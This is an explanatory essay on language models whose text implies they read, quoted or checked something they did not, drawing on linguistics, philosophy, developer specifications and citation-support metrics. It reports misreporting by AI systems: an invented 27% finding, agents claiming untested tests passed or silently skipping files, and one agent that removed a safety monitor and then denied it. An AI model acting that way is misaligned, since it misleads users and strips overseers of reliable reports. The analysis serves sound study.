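# When a language model's text implies that it read, quoted or checked something it did not

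## What a sentence implies about how its writer knows

Most statements of fact convey something about the world and also give some indication of how the writer knows it. Someone who writes "according to the annual report, sales fell" tells readers about sales and also implies having consulted the report. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely produce such sentences when they summarise papers, quote documents, describe photographs or report that they ran a test. Sometimes a model uses the same wording when it had no such paper, photograph or test result, or when it had one but took the statement from somewhere else. This failure differs from an ordinary factual mistake because the statement about the world can be correct while the indication of how the writer knows it is false.

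In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a research paper in April 2026. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper and knew this was false. For the paper, *Rhyme and reason* (2018), Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops about environmental change with two community groups, one in Manchester for people living with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees. They chose five of the poems and interpreted them to learn how the participants understood floods, pollution and climate. The study was qualitative and did not look at memory, and Illingworth confirms that the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. The summary also gave the paper's year as 2019 instead of 2018.

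Illingworth writes that he asked for a summary but does not say whether he gave the model the paper's text. If he did not, the model was composing a plausible account of a paper it had no copy of. If he did, the model still produced a figure that could not have come from the paper. In both cases, a reader who asks for a summary and gets one will assume it is based on the paper. Illingworth calls a number like 27% "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked", and admits that if the paper had been someone else's, he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone.

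### Content and evidential claim

The *content* of a sentence like the one about poetry is what it conveys about its subject. Its *evidential claim* is what it conveys, openly or by implication, about how its writer came to know that content. "I checked the invoice and the total is £340" makes the evidential claim openly. "The total is £340" implies the same claim if the writer is answering someone who said "please look at the invoice".

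When a writer attributes a remark to a paper, as in "the paper notes that rents rose", the content includes the claim that the remark is in the paper, which anyone with a copy can check. The evidential claim is that the writer got the remark from the paper. This would be false if the writer had never opened the paper and had only heard about the remark from a colleague, even if the paper does contain it.

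Listeners can question a marker of source without questioning the rest of the sentence. In *Speaking about knowledge* (2023), the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald shows this with an exchange in Wanka Quechua, a language whose speakers mark the source of what they say. One speaker says, with the marker for hearsay, "They say you entered my house." The other questions the source rather than the accusation, replying, "WHO says that?!" The first speaker then gives a better source, saying that lots of people saw the other do it.

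### Languages that require a source

Linguists call the grammatical marking of information source *evidentiality*. By Aikhenvald's count, researchers have described such systems in more than a quarter of the world's languages. Tariana, an Arawak language of north-west Amazonia, has one of the most elaborate, with five markers. Speakers must choose one in nearly every main clause (the future tense is exempt). Aikhenvald's *Tenets of the 'unseen'* (2019) illustrates the markers with sentences from fieldwork in 2012, all about the speaker's younger uncle and some chicken.

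| Tariana verb | Meaning | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|
| di-merita-naka | he is frying it | The speaker sees him. |
| di-merita-mha | he is frying it | The speaker smells the chicken but cannot see him. |
| di-merita-nhi-ka | he has fried it | The speaker sees grease on his hands and smells the chicken on him. |
| di-merita-si-ka | he has fried it | The speaker assumes so: he can afford chicken and looks well fed. |
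| di-merita-pida-ka | he has fried it | Somebody told the speaker. |

Tariana speakers who choose the wrong marker for how they know something can be accused of incompetence or, worse, sorcery, since others may suspect that a person who claims knowledge they shouldn't have got it by magic. Portuguese has no such markers, so when Tariana speakers switch to it, they use phrases like *eu vi* ("I saw") and *eu escutei* ("I heard") instead.

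English speakers can choose whether to say how they know something. Aikhenvald points out in *Evidentiality* (2004) that phrases such as "they say" and "I hear that" are optional and form no grammatical system. The same is true of "according to", "the paper notes" and "I checked". In *New perspectives on evidentials* (2007), Aikhenvald and LaPolla quote another linguist's wish for evidential suffixes in English courtrooms. If a witness had to add a "seen" marker to the verb "shoplift", the lawyer would not need to ask how the witness knew.

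Speakers can still lie when an evidential marker is obligatory, by deliberately choosing the wrong one. The categories also don't always suit readers of machine-written text. Tariana speakers use the "assumed" marker for what they have read, because they treat writing as generally available knowledge. That marker would therefore not distinguish someone who has just read a page from someone relying on common knowledge, which is very nearly the most important distinction for a language model. Speakers of Shipibo-Konibo, another Amazonian language, instead prefer the "reported" marker for newspapers and books.

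### Being sure and having looked

An evidential claim is about how someone knows something, which is a separate question from how sure they are, though the two are easy to confuse. A detective may be certain who committed a crime from reasoning alone, and a birdwatcher may see a bird clearly without knowing whether it was a hawk or a falcon. Aikhenvald insists that evidentiality has no direct connection with truth or reliability.

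English often mixes how a speaker knows something with how sure they are. The usual example is "must", which signals that the speaker is drawing a conclusion from evidence and that the evidence falls short of knowledge. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) cites a car advertisement in which the speedometer shows 38,000 miles and the seller adds that "it must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". Someone watching the rain through a window would not say that it must be raining. Similarly, "they say" marks hearsay but also tends to suggest doubt, while the hearsay marker of Nhêengatú, a lingua franca of the same part of Amazonia as Tariana, does not suggest doubt.

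A formal definition helps to separate a speaker's commitment to a statement from the source of their information. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, adopt a framework that represents a speaker's information as a set M of possible worlds, the ways things could be as far as the speaker can tell. M is *veridical* for a statement p if p is true in every world in M. It is *nonveridical* if p is true in at least one world in M and false in at least one other. Full commitment to p corresponds to a veridical M, and hedging to a nonveridical one. Neither definition depends on how the speaker arrived at M, so an eyewitness and someone with a baseless conviction can have the same M.

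Actual usage in Turkish is messier than the definitions. Grammars traditionally describe *gör-dü* as "saw", said by someone who witnessed the event, and *gör-müş* as "apparently saw" or "reportedly saw". Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences in which the information always came from somebody else, either a trusted source such as a text message from the municipality or a less trusted one such as the lady next door. Participants used the "witnessed" form in 48.5% of completions with trusted sources and 36.5% with distrusted ones, while the "reported" form rose from 23.1% to 33.9%. Trust should have made no difference if the suffix marked only whether the speaker had witnessed the event. The ten language models in the same study showed no stable pattern of this kind. A single suffix can evidently convey both the speaker's source and the speaker's commitment to the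 claim, which is a reason to be careful about inferring one from the other, though they remain separate questions.

This confusion matters in practice when people try to make models flag their own reliability. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) prompted models to answer questions and include one expression of how confident they were. One of the question sets, BoolQ, normally supplies a passage with each yes-or-no question, but the researchers withheld the passages. The models therefore had no passage to take an answer from, whether they answered with something like "certainly" or something like "possibly". A user could learn from a perfectly calibrated "certainly" how often to expect such answers to be right, but not whether the model had looked anything up.

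### Four combinations

What a sentence states and what it implies about how its writer knows can each be true or false, which gives four cases. Suppose a public library's annual report lists 41,000 visits for 2025 and, on the line above, 47,000 for 2024. A user asks a model what the report gives for 2025.

| | Evidential claim true | Evidential claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Content true** | The user attached the report. The model takes the figure from the right line: "The report gives 41,000 visits." | The user forgot to attach the report. The model produces the figure from memory: "The report gives 41,000 visits." |
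| **Content false** | The user attached the report. The model takes the figure from the line for 2024: "The report gives 47,000 visits." | The user forgot to attach the report. The model guesses: "The report gives 52,000 visits." |

A fact-checker who opens the report will catch both errors in the bottom row but won't learn from the check that they have different causes. The model that answered 47,000 misread a document, and a clearer layout might have helped, while the model that answered 52,000 had no document and needed the attachment. The 27% in Illingworth's summary is the same kind of error as the 52,000, whether or not the model had his paper, because the figure isn't in the paper and so can't have been taken from it.

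In the top right-hand cell, the fact-checker finds 41,000 in the report, as the model wrote, and passes the sentence. Illingworth recommends asking for the original source of every number and opening it, which he reckons takes about two minutes. This is a good habit and would have exposed the 27% at once. But it can't expose a false account of where the model got a correct figure, because the check compares the sentence with the report, and they agree.

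Implying that a model has read a report can mislead the user even when the figure it gives is correct. That one figure often does no harm, but the user now believes that the model has the report, and will ask about opening hours and staff costs expecting equally reliable answers. The model recalled the first answer from memory, which may well fail on the second. The problem is worse when the user wanted the check itself. A programmer who reads "I ran the tests and they all pass" is relying on the model having run them, and if it didn't, it is only luck if they pass when somebody does.

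### Where a model's sentence can come from

How such sentences come about depends on a few facts about how language models work. A model generates text one word (or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. In symbols, the model computes

P(next word | context; weights).

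The *weights* are billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted its training text well. *Parametric memory* is the information the weights hold as a result, such as the capital of Peru or the gist of a much-discussed paper. The *context* is everything the model receives for the current answer: the user's question, any attached documents or images, the earlier conversation, and the answer so far.

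Software commonly adds to a model's context in two ways. In *retrieval*, it searches the web or a collection of documents and inserts the passages it finds. In a *tool call*, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a file or run a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. A model that takes many such steps is an *agent*, and the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results is its *transcript*.

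The *provenance* of a claim is its actual source, either the context or parametric memory. A claim is *grounded* if the model drew it from something in its context, and *inferred* if the model reconstructed it from memory, reasoning or guesswork. Karakaş and Şimşek classify many of language models' reliability problems as problems of provenance, which concern whether a claim rests on the input, retrieved documents, parametric memory, inference or nothing.

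A model that writes "The report gives 41,000 visits" could have got the figure in several ways. The user may have pasted in the page, or a search may have returned it or only a news story about it. The model may have opened the file with a tool call, seen the figure in training, worked it out from a monthly average, or guessed it by chance. In every case, the model computes the next word from its context and weights, and the word doesn't show which of the two the figure came from. Tariana grammar would require a marker for how the speaker knows, but a model would generate that marker in the same way as every other word, so it could be wrong too.

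The user may not know what was in the context. Simon Willison, a software developer, was testing ChatGPT in 2025 when he realised that it had his location from earlier chats, and he had to start the experiment again. The system was adding a summary of past conversations to the context without showing it to the user. A user therefore can't always tell from an answer whether the model guessed or used information in its context.

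To find out, someone has to check evidence outside the sentence, most obviously the transcript. A complete transcript would show whether the model received the report and whether a test run took place. If the model received the report and the figure was also in its weights, the transcript would not show which one it had used.

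## Whether a model's text can falsely claim observation

A user who reads "The report gives 41,000 visits" and later learns that no report ever reached the model may feel lied to. Some philosophers would answer that nobody claimed anything, because language models can't make claims. The argument against them has four steps:

1. Some phrasings convey that whoever wrote them read, saw or did something.
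2. They convey this when a language model produces them, too.
3. In some cases the model never received the material or never took the action.
4. In those cases the text misleads its readers, whatever the model intended, if it intended anything.

### What "the paper argues" implies

Speakers routinely convey more than they state. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained this by treating conversation as cooperative. People expect each other to be as informative as the purpose requires, to have adequate evidence for what they say, to stay relevant and to be clear. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't stated that the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless if it were shut, so the driver assumes it is open. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this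 way an *implicature*.

Similar reasoning applies when a user asks for a summary of an attached paper and the model replies, "The paper argues that rents rose because building slowed." A cooperative writer would give such a detail only with adequate evidence. The obvious evidence is the attachment, and a writer relying on something else would have mentioned it. So the user concludes that the model read the attachment, although the model never said it did.

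Grice also distinguished implicatures from statements by testing whether the speaker can cancel them without contradiction. A speaker can consistently say "The paper argues that rents rose, though I only know it from a review", but "I read the paper, though I have never opened it" is a contradiction. So "I read the paper" states that the speaker read it, while "the paper argues" can only imply it.

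On most philosophical accounts, liars state something they believe to be false, whereas a person can mislead by stating something true. The stock example is Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers met him on a river, failed to recognise him and asked where Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and they hurried on. When a model writes "the paper argues" and describes the argument correctly without having had the paper, its text is closer to Athanasius's reply than to a lie, except that Athanasius knew he was misleading his pursuers.

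People say "Darwin argues that species change" without having read Darwin, and nobody feels cheated, because the phrase alone implies only that the speaker knows of the work. How much more it implies depends on the question. If a user asks what economists think of rent control, "a well-known paper argues that it reduces supply" implies only general knowledge. After "please summarise the attached paper", the same words imply that the model read it. "The paper never mentions Bristol" implies even more, since a writer could hardly know that without reading or searching the whole text. Whether a phrasing implies reading therefore depends on the conversation, so a list of suspicious phrases would be no use for detecting false claims.

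### Whether a machine can testify

Wójcik's *Chatbot Confabulation*, a dialogue with a chatbot, contains one objection to extending this to models. The chatbot's replies include the argument that conventions about phrases like "the paper states" developed among speakers with experience of the world and a reputation to lose. On this argument, language models have picked up the wording without either.

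In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues more broadly that text from current language models can't serve the same purpose as a person's words. Benson-Tilsen says that people who read each other's words care mainly about the thinking that produced them, and that these models' text doesn't have that kind of thinking behind it. Benson-Tilsen concludes that people shouldn't share or read model text as if a person had written it.

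Some philosophers of language reach a similar conclusion by asking what an assertion is. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that an output is an assertion only if it has the function of describing how things are and the people who deal with its producer can sanction that producer. They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, and that further training for accuracy may let it meet the first but not the second. Freiman and Miller take a middle position in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), using the term "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that can play a similar role to testimony without being testimony.

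Even if all of this is right, the second step still stands, because it requires only that the text convey something to its readers. A station departure board that reads "on time" conveys something about the train to passengers, and it would be odd to defend a faulty board by saying that boards can't assert anything. Implicature is harder to separate from a speaker, since Grice treated it as part of what a speaker means. But the user who concluded that the attachment had been read relied only on the request, the reply and the expectation that replies are cooperative. That expectation is reasonable because companies sell chatbots as assistants that answer questions.

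Critics of Benson-Tilsen's essay object that plenty of human speech has no investigation behind it either, and that readers should check any doubtful source, human or machine. They also point out that a reader can question a model more easily than a book or a dead author. Questioning helps with an unclear explanation, but much less with a claim to have looked at something, because the model's answer to "Did you really open the file?" can be as false as the original claim. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which one of the company's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

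A model's text also becomes testimony when somebody passes it on. Suppose a lawyer pastes a model's sentence "We reviewed all forty contracts" into a letter to a client. The lawyer has asserted it, and the client can complain or sue if nobody reviewed them. So even someone who fully agrees with Benson-Tilsen's essay has a reason to want the model's sentence to be true.

### What counts as having looked

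Users who ask whether a model looked at a photo mostly want to know whether the answer rests on the photo, and for that purpose it is enough to ask whether the photo reached the model's context. Someone could accept that the words convey observation but reject the third step by arguing that language models never observe anything. "I looked at your photo" would then be false every time a model produced it, even with the photo attached, so there would be no special failure to explain when the photo was missing. This objection relies on a more demanding sense of "observe" than these users need, perhaps one that requires experience.

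"I've just checked the file" refers to a particular event, and training on the same paper months earlier doesn't make it true. A user who asks about an attachment wants to know about that attachment, which may be a draft, a corrected edition or a different paper with a similar title. A general claim to have read something is harder to judge. A person who read a novel ten years ago can truthfully say "I've read it", so perhaps a model's "I have read *Hamlet*" should also count as true if the model processed the play in training.

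A model may also have access to only part of a text. The chatbot in Wójcik's dialogue says that a system may fetch a document's title and description but not its text, extract the text in garbled form, or cut it off after the opening sections. Long conversations raise the same problem. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) noted that ChatGPT drops parts of conversations that grow too long, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. OpenAI has since replaced that version.

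Whether a model's text falsely claims observation depends on what the model received. If it received only a paper's abstract, "the abstract reports a rise in rents" is fine, but "the paper never mentions Bristol" implies a search of the full text that didn't happen. The reader is misinformed even if the model had no way to tell that the document was incomplete, though in that case the fault lies mostly with the surrounding software.

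### Misleading without meaning to

Calling text misleading is a weaker claim than calling it deceptive. Deception is normally deliberate, and nobody has established that models have intentions of the relevant kind. But something can mislead without intent, as a stopped clock misleads people about the time. Text misleads in this sense if a reasonable reader, taking it in the ordinary way, would form a false belief about how the writer knows something, even if a suspicious reader might not.

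Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and developers could cite it as a warning to everyone. The notice might cancel the implicature that every figure is right, but it does little to cancel "I opened the file and checked", because readers naturally take a mistake to be something that happens while reading a file, such as taking a number from the wrong line. Readers would need a different warning, that the program may describe opening files it never opened.

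The four steps therefore support only the conclusion that a model's text can falsely convey that its writer looked at something, and that readers can be worse off for believing it. They do not settle whether the model is dishonest, although the usual names for the failure tend to presuppose an answer.

### Hallucination, confabulation, lying and bullshit

"Hallucination" is the most common name. A person who hallucinates seems to see something that isn't there, so the word suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally malfunctions. Researchers use it more loosely, for output that conflicts with the input or with known facts. This looser use implies nothing about a model's inner life, but it leaves out correct figures given with a false account of their source.

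The term "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes how some patients with memory damage fill gaps with invented recollections that they sincerely believe. Applied to a language model, the term captures the fluency of the invented account without suggesting that the model perceived anything. It still implies something like sincere belief, and a gap in memory that the invention fills.

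For a false claim to have read a report to be a lie, the model would have to represent internally that it had not read the report and still produce the claim. This could happen, and researchers can look for such representations. The output alone can't show whether it did, because "I read the report" looks the same whether or not the model has any internal record of what it received.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) made "bullshit" a technical term in philosophy. It distinguishes bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true, from liars, who care about the truth because they want to hide it. One of Frankfurt's examples is a complaint about what a speaker implied she knew. Fania Pascal, recovering from having her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she didn't know what a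 run-over dog feels like.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish "soft" bullshit, produced without concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit because the system is designed to produce text that looks like human writing. It would be hard bullshit only if the system had the right sort of intentions. They reject the term "hallucination" because it implies that the model misperceives something and tries to convey what it perceived.

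In a reply of sorts, Wójcik argues that chatbots couldn't be such formidable programmers without keeping track of what they know and don't know. The argument has some force, since an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the right line is plainly responding to the facts. But a failed program gives immediate feedback and a summary of an unread paper does not, so a model that is careful when programming could still be careless when summarizing.

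"Bullshit" is also impractical as a name for false claims of observation. Hicks and colleagues apply it to all of ChatGPT's output, true or false, because the same process generates all of it. Users need a word that distinguishes between the model that copied 41,000 from the right line of the library's report and the model that had no report, but in this usage both would be bullshitting.

| Name | What it assumes about the model | Why it fits false claims of observation poorly |
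|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | It perceives, and sometimes misperceives | In common use it concerns wrong content, so it can miss a correct figure with a false source |
| Confabulation | It sincerely believes an invented memory | Nobody can read sincerity off the text |
| Lying | It represents the truth and states the opposite | It needs evidence about the model's internal state |
| Bullshit | It has no concern for truth | It covers grounded and ungrounded output alike |

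### A definition that leaves intent out

The dispute over names is about the model's state. A definition can avoid it by comparing the text with events outside the model:

*A text falsely claims observation if, read in its conversation, it conveys that its writer received some material or took some action, and a complete record of what the model received and did contains no such event.*

To apply this definition, a checker first writes down what the sentence conveys. "I went through the invoices and the total is £340" conveys that the model went through the invoices. The checker then searches the transcript for the invoices, either attached by the user or returned by a tool. If they aren't there, the claim to have gone through them is false. The checker doesn't need a theory of belief or intention, or to know whether the total is correct. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM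 Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition to test agents' reports of their own work.

Checking a claim still requires judgement. Two checkers may disagree about what "the paper argues" conveys in a given conversation, and an incomplete record can make a true claim look false. The definition also covers only whether the model received the material, so "The report gives 41,000" passes even if the model received the library's report but took the figure from memory.

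#### Role-play

A user writing a detective story asks the model to play the pathologist, and the model writes "I examined the body at dawn." The record contains no body, but the user set up the fiction and isn't misled about the model. The text doesn't convey an observation by its real writer, so the definition doesn't apply. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes a similar case, in which a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. The model's answer attributes an unemployment figure to a finance ministry, and OpenAI comments that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

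The exemption depends on both sides knowing about the fiction. If a shop instructs its chatbot to tell customers "I've checked with the warehouse" when no check takes place, the customers don't know the check is made up, so the claim is false under the definition. OpenAI's 2025 rules might still have let the model comply, since developers could explicitly override the rule against lying. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot to deny knowing that it is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI marked the denial as correct behaviour. OpenAI added that misleading people with a model's output may breach its usage policies.

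#### A conventional "I see"

"I see a crack in the second photo" requires a photograph in the record. In "I see, so you'd rather move in June", the same words mean roughly "I understand" and require no photograph. Software that only searched for perception verbs would flag both sentences. In 2025, OpenAI similarly allowed models to answer "how are you?" naturally where this was unlikely to make the user think the model was human.

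#### A correctly remembered quotation

A model asked for the opening line of *Pride and Prejudice* can give it word for word from its weights, and the answer implies only that the model knows the line. But if the user uploads a new edition to check the wording, the upload fails, and the model answers "The attached edition opens with" the same line, it falsely implies that it read the file. The implication is false even if the quotation matches the edition exactly, and the user is relying on it to find out whether that edition changed anything.

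#### Silence about a gap

Suppose a user asks an agent to review forty files, and the agent opens thirty-one and lists six problems without mentioning the nine it skipped. Every sentence in its report may be true, but the report implies that the agent reviewed all forty, because a cooperative reviewer would have mentioned skipping nine. This is an ordinary Gricean implicature, and it counts as false under the definition. It is weaker than the explicit claim "I reviewed all forty files", and it would not arise if the user had asked only for the worst problems. Smyth and colleagues sensibly record the two separately, as omission and explicit overclaim, and use "misleading" to cover both.

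### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes white lies and false impressions that Claude intentionally creates through technically true statements or selective framing, so Athanasius's answer to his pursuers would break the rule. These norms apply to sincere assertions, not to role-play that a user has set up. When Claude makes claims about its work, Anthropic expects it to meet the standard of a conscientious professional, which includes honesty about what it did and didn't do.

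OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the guidance under five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model that falsely says "I ran the tests" is not being truthful about what it does, even if the tests would have passed.

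In 2025, OpenAI told its models not to mislead people through intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Both prohibitions, like Anthropic's ban on false impressions, depend on intent, so a developer could argue that a model breaks neither if it falsely writes "I checked the file" without intending to mislead. But OpenAI also required models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", with no condition about intent. That duty, like Anthropic's requirement that Claude be honest about what it did and didn't do, is closer to the record-based definition.

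Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version of the Spec similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, the model should make its actions legible to the people overseeing it. Users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this change. OpenAI acknowledges, as it did with the previous version, that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

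## How support for a claim is measured, and what the measure leaves out

Readers rarely have a record of what a model received, but they can usually open the sources it cites. Most research on citations therefore measures *support*, meaning whether a source, read by itself, backs up the statement that cites it. Judging support requires only the source and the statement, so people can do it with some training, and software can do it for thousands of answers. But those two texts alone don't show whether the model used the source.

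### Attributable to identified sources

Much of this research builds on a definition that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement s is *attributable to identified sources*, or AIS, if the system supplies a source P along with it and an ordinary hearer would affirm:

> According to P, s.

The source P can be a paragraph, a web page, a table or several of these together. The hearer also has to know what the statement s means. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". Those words could be about anyone, so raters judge the full statement, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A paragraph with his date of birth and the album's release date supports it, although the rater has to work out the age.

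Rashkin and colleagues first ask raters whether they can understand the system's output without seeing the source, because raters who can see it may use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer. The raters then read the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the output. One slightly altered detail is enough for a "no". The raters do not judge whether the source is right, so a statement copied from an inaccurate web page passes.

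In the AIS test, a hearer compares a source P with a statement s and decides whether to affirm the sentence "According to P, s." The phrase "according to" usually implies that the writer consulted the source, but in this test the hearer can affirm the sentence even if the writer never saw P.

### Automating the judgement

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an *entailment model* instead. This classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise supports the hypothesis. If the premise is "Visits fell from 47,000 in 2024 to 41,000 in 2025", the model should label "The library had 41,000 visits in 2025" as supported and "The library had 41,000 visits in 2024" as unsupported. Developers train such models on pairs of texts with known answers.

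AutoAIS applies an entailment model to the AIS question, with the source as the premise and the system's statement as the hypothesis. In *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), Bohnet, Tran and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter model that scored each pair between 0 and 1, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as supported. A system's AutoAIS score is the share of its answers counted as supported.

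Bohnet and colleagues also had five trained raters judge each system's answers to 1,000 questions. Across systems, the AutoAIS and human scores correlated at 0.96, so AutoAIS is a good way to tell which of two systems cites better. For individual answers the correlation was much lower and varied more, and Bohnet and colleagues advise against reading single scores too closely. *RARR* (2022), an earlier project using the method, reported a correlation of 0.74 and some tendency for the entailment model to pass unsupported sentences.

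### Citation recall and citation precision

AutoAIS gives one verdict on one answer and its source, but chatbots often write several sentences with several citations each. ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), scores such answers in two ways. Let the answer consist of statements s₁ to sₙ, where sᵢ cites the set of passages Cᵢ. Let φ(premise, hypothesis) be 1 if the entailment model classifies the premise as supporting the hypothesis, and 0 otherwise.

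*Citation recall* measures whether the citations fully support the answer. A statement sᵢ has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(all passages in Cᵢ joined, sᵢ) = 1. Otherwise its recall is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

*Citation precision* is meant to catch citations that contribute nothing. A passage c in Cᵢ is "irrelevant" if both of these conditions hold:

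- φ(c, sᵢ) = 0, so c alone does not support the statement.
- φ(the other passages in Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1, so the others support it without c.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the public library from the earlier example, and the answer has three statements and four citations.

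| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library had 41,000 visits in 2025. | A: the annual report, with that figure | 1 | A: 1 |
| | B: a web page of opening hours | | B: 0 |
| The library's Saturday reading room closed in March 2025. | C: council minutes that record the closure | 1 | C: 1 |
| The library employs 12 people. | D: a news story about the library's café, with no staff numbers | 0 | D: 0 |

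Recall is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3, and precision is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1/2. Passage B is irrelevant because it does not support the first statement and A supports that statement without B. Passage D does not count as irrelevant, since removing it leaves nothing that supports the third statement. It still scores 0 because that statement has a recall of 0. The third statement, that the library employs 12 people, may well be true, but D does not support it.

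If B had been a press release that repeated the figure of 41,000, it would have scored 1 and precision would have been 3/4. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise this redundancy, because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

ALCE gives less credit for partial support. Suppose one statement gives both the visits and the closure, and cites the annual report, the press release and the council minutes. The report supports only half of the statement, and the press release and minutes together support all of it, so ALCE counts the report as "irrelevant". It counts the press release as irrelevant for the same reason. Precision is therefore 1/3, although every passage supports part of the statement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, but they could not fix it because no available model could reliably recognise partial support.

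A system can also get high scores with a poor answer. One that copied out the top search result as its answer and cited it scored 99.4% on both recall and precision, but the text read badly and contained fewer of the correct answers than ChatGPT's normal output. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness as well.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

The library calculation assumes that φ is always right. In Gao and colleagues' check, their entailment model agreed with people on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. More recent evaluations often use a general-purpose language model instead.

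*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of human and model judgments of support. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplies human assessors. The assessors and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, labelled sentences from 45 systems as having full, partial or no support. When the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two matched on 56% of 6,742 sentences. Given how often each used the three labels, about 34% would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33.

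GPT-4o also labeled fewer sentences "no support", 18% against the assessors' 35%. The two sets of labels still ranked the systems similarly when averaged over each system.

The assessors also made mistakes. An independent judge reread 537 cases where GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o more often. Some assessors had missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage. Others had marked "full support" for a passage that contained none, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they were relying on what they already knew about the topic rather than on the passage.

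Assessments from 2026 examined widely different material. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* covered long answers to research questions, *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* covered claims from AI search, and *Verifiable by Construction* covered clinical claims, each paired with a word-for-word quotation as its evidence. *GANDR* tested a tool that audits legal answers.

| Assessment | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
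|---|---|---|
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether sources fully support a claim | 69% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Whether a claim is supported (three judges) | 80.4% to 95.0% |
| *GANDR* | Which of four verdicts fits a claim | 45.8% (kappa 0.275) |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Full, partial or no support | 88.6% and 91.4% (kappa 0.810 and 0.858) |

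The percentages aren't directly comparable, since it is harder to agree on four verdicts than on two. The legal tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed about which verdict applied. Still, the two annotators agreed on 88.5% of the same kind of items, so high agreement was possible. The clinical judge did about as well as a second person would have, probably because a short quotation is hard to misread.

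Automatic judges can be more lenient or stricter than human reviewers, so evaluators can't apply the same correction to all of them. In 85% of the disagreements in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the model accepted a claim as fully supported and the researchers did not. But the clinical judge was stricter in every one of its disagreements with either annotator.

An automatic judge's agreement with people, measured in advance, may also no longer hold once developers build the judge into their system. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a team that removed citations that a judge similar to the official one would reject. The team's automatic support score in one TREC 2025 track rose from 0.83 to 0.99. In another track, where people did the scoring, its methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks set different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive, but Gao and colleagues saw a smaller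 effect on a single task. When they generated four answers and kept the one with the best automatic recall, the automatic score exceeded the human score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.6 points without this selection.

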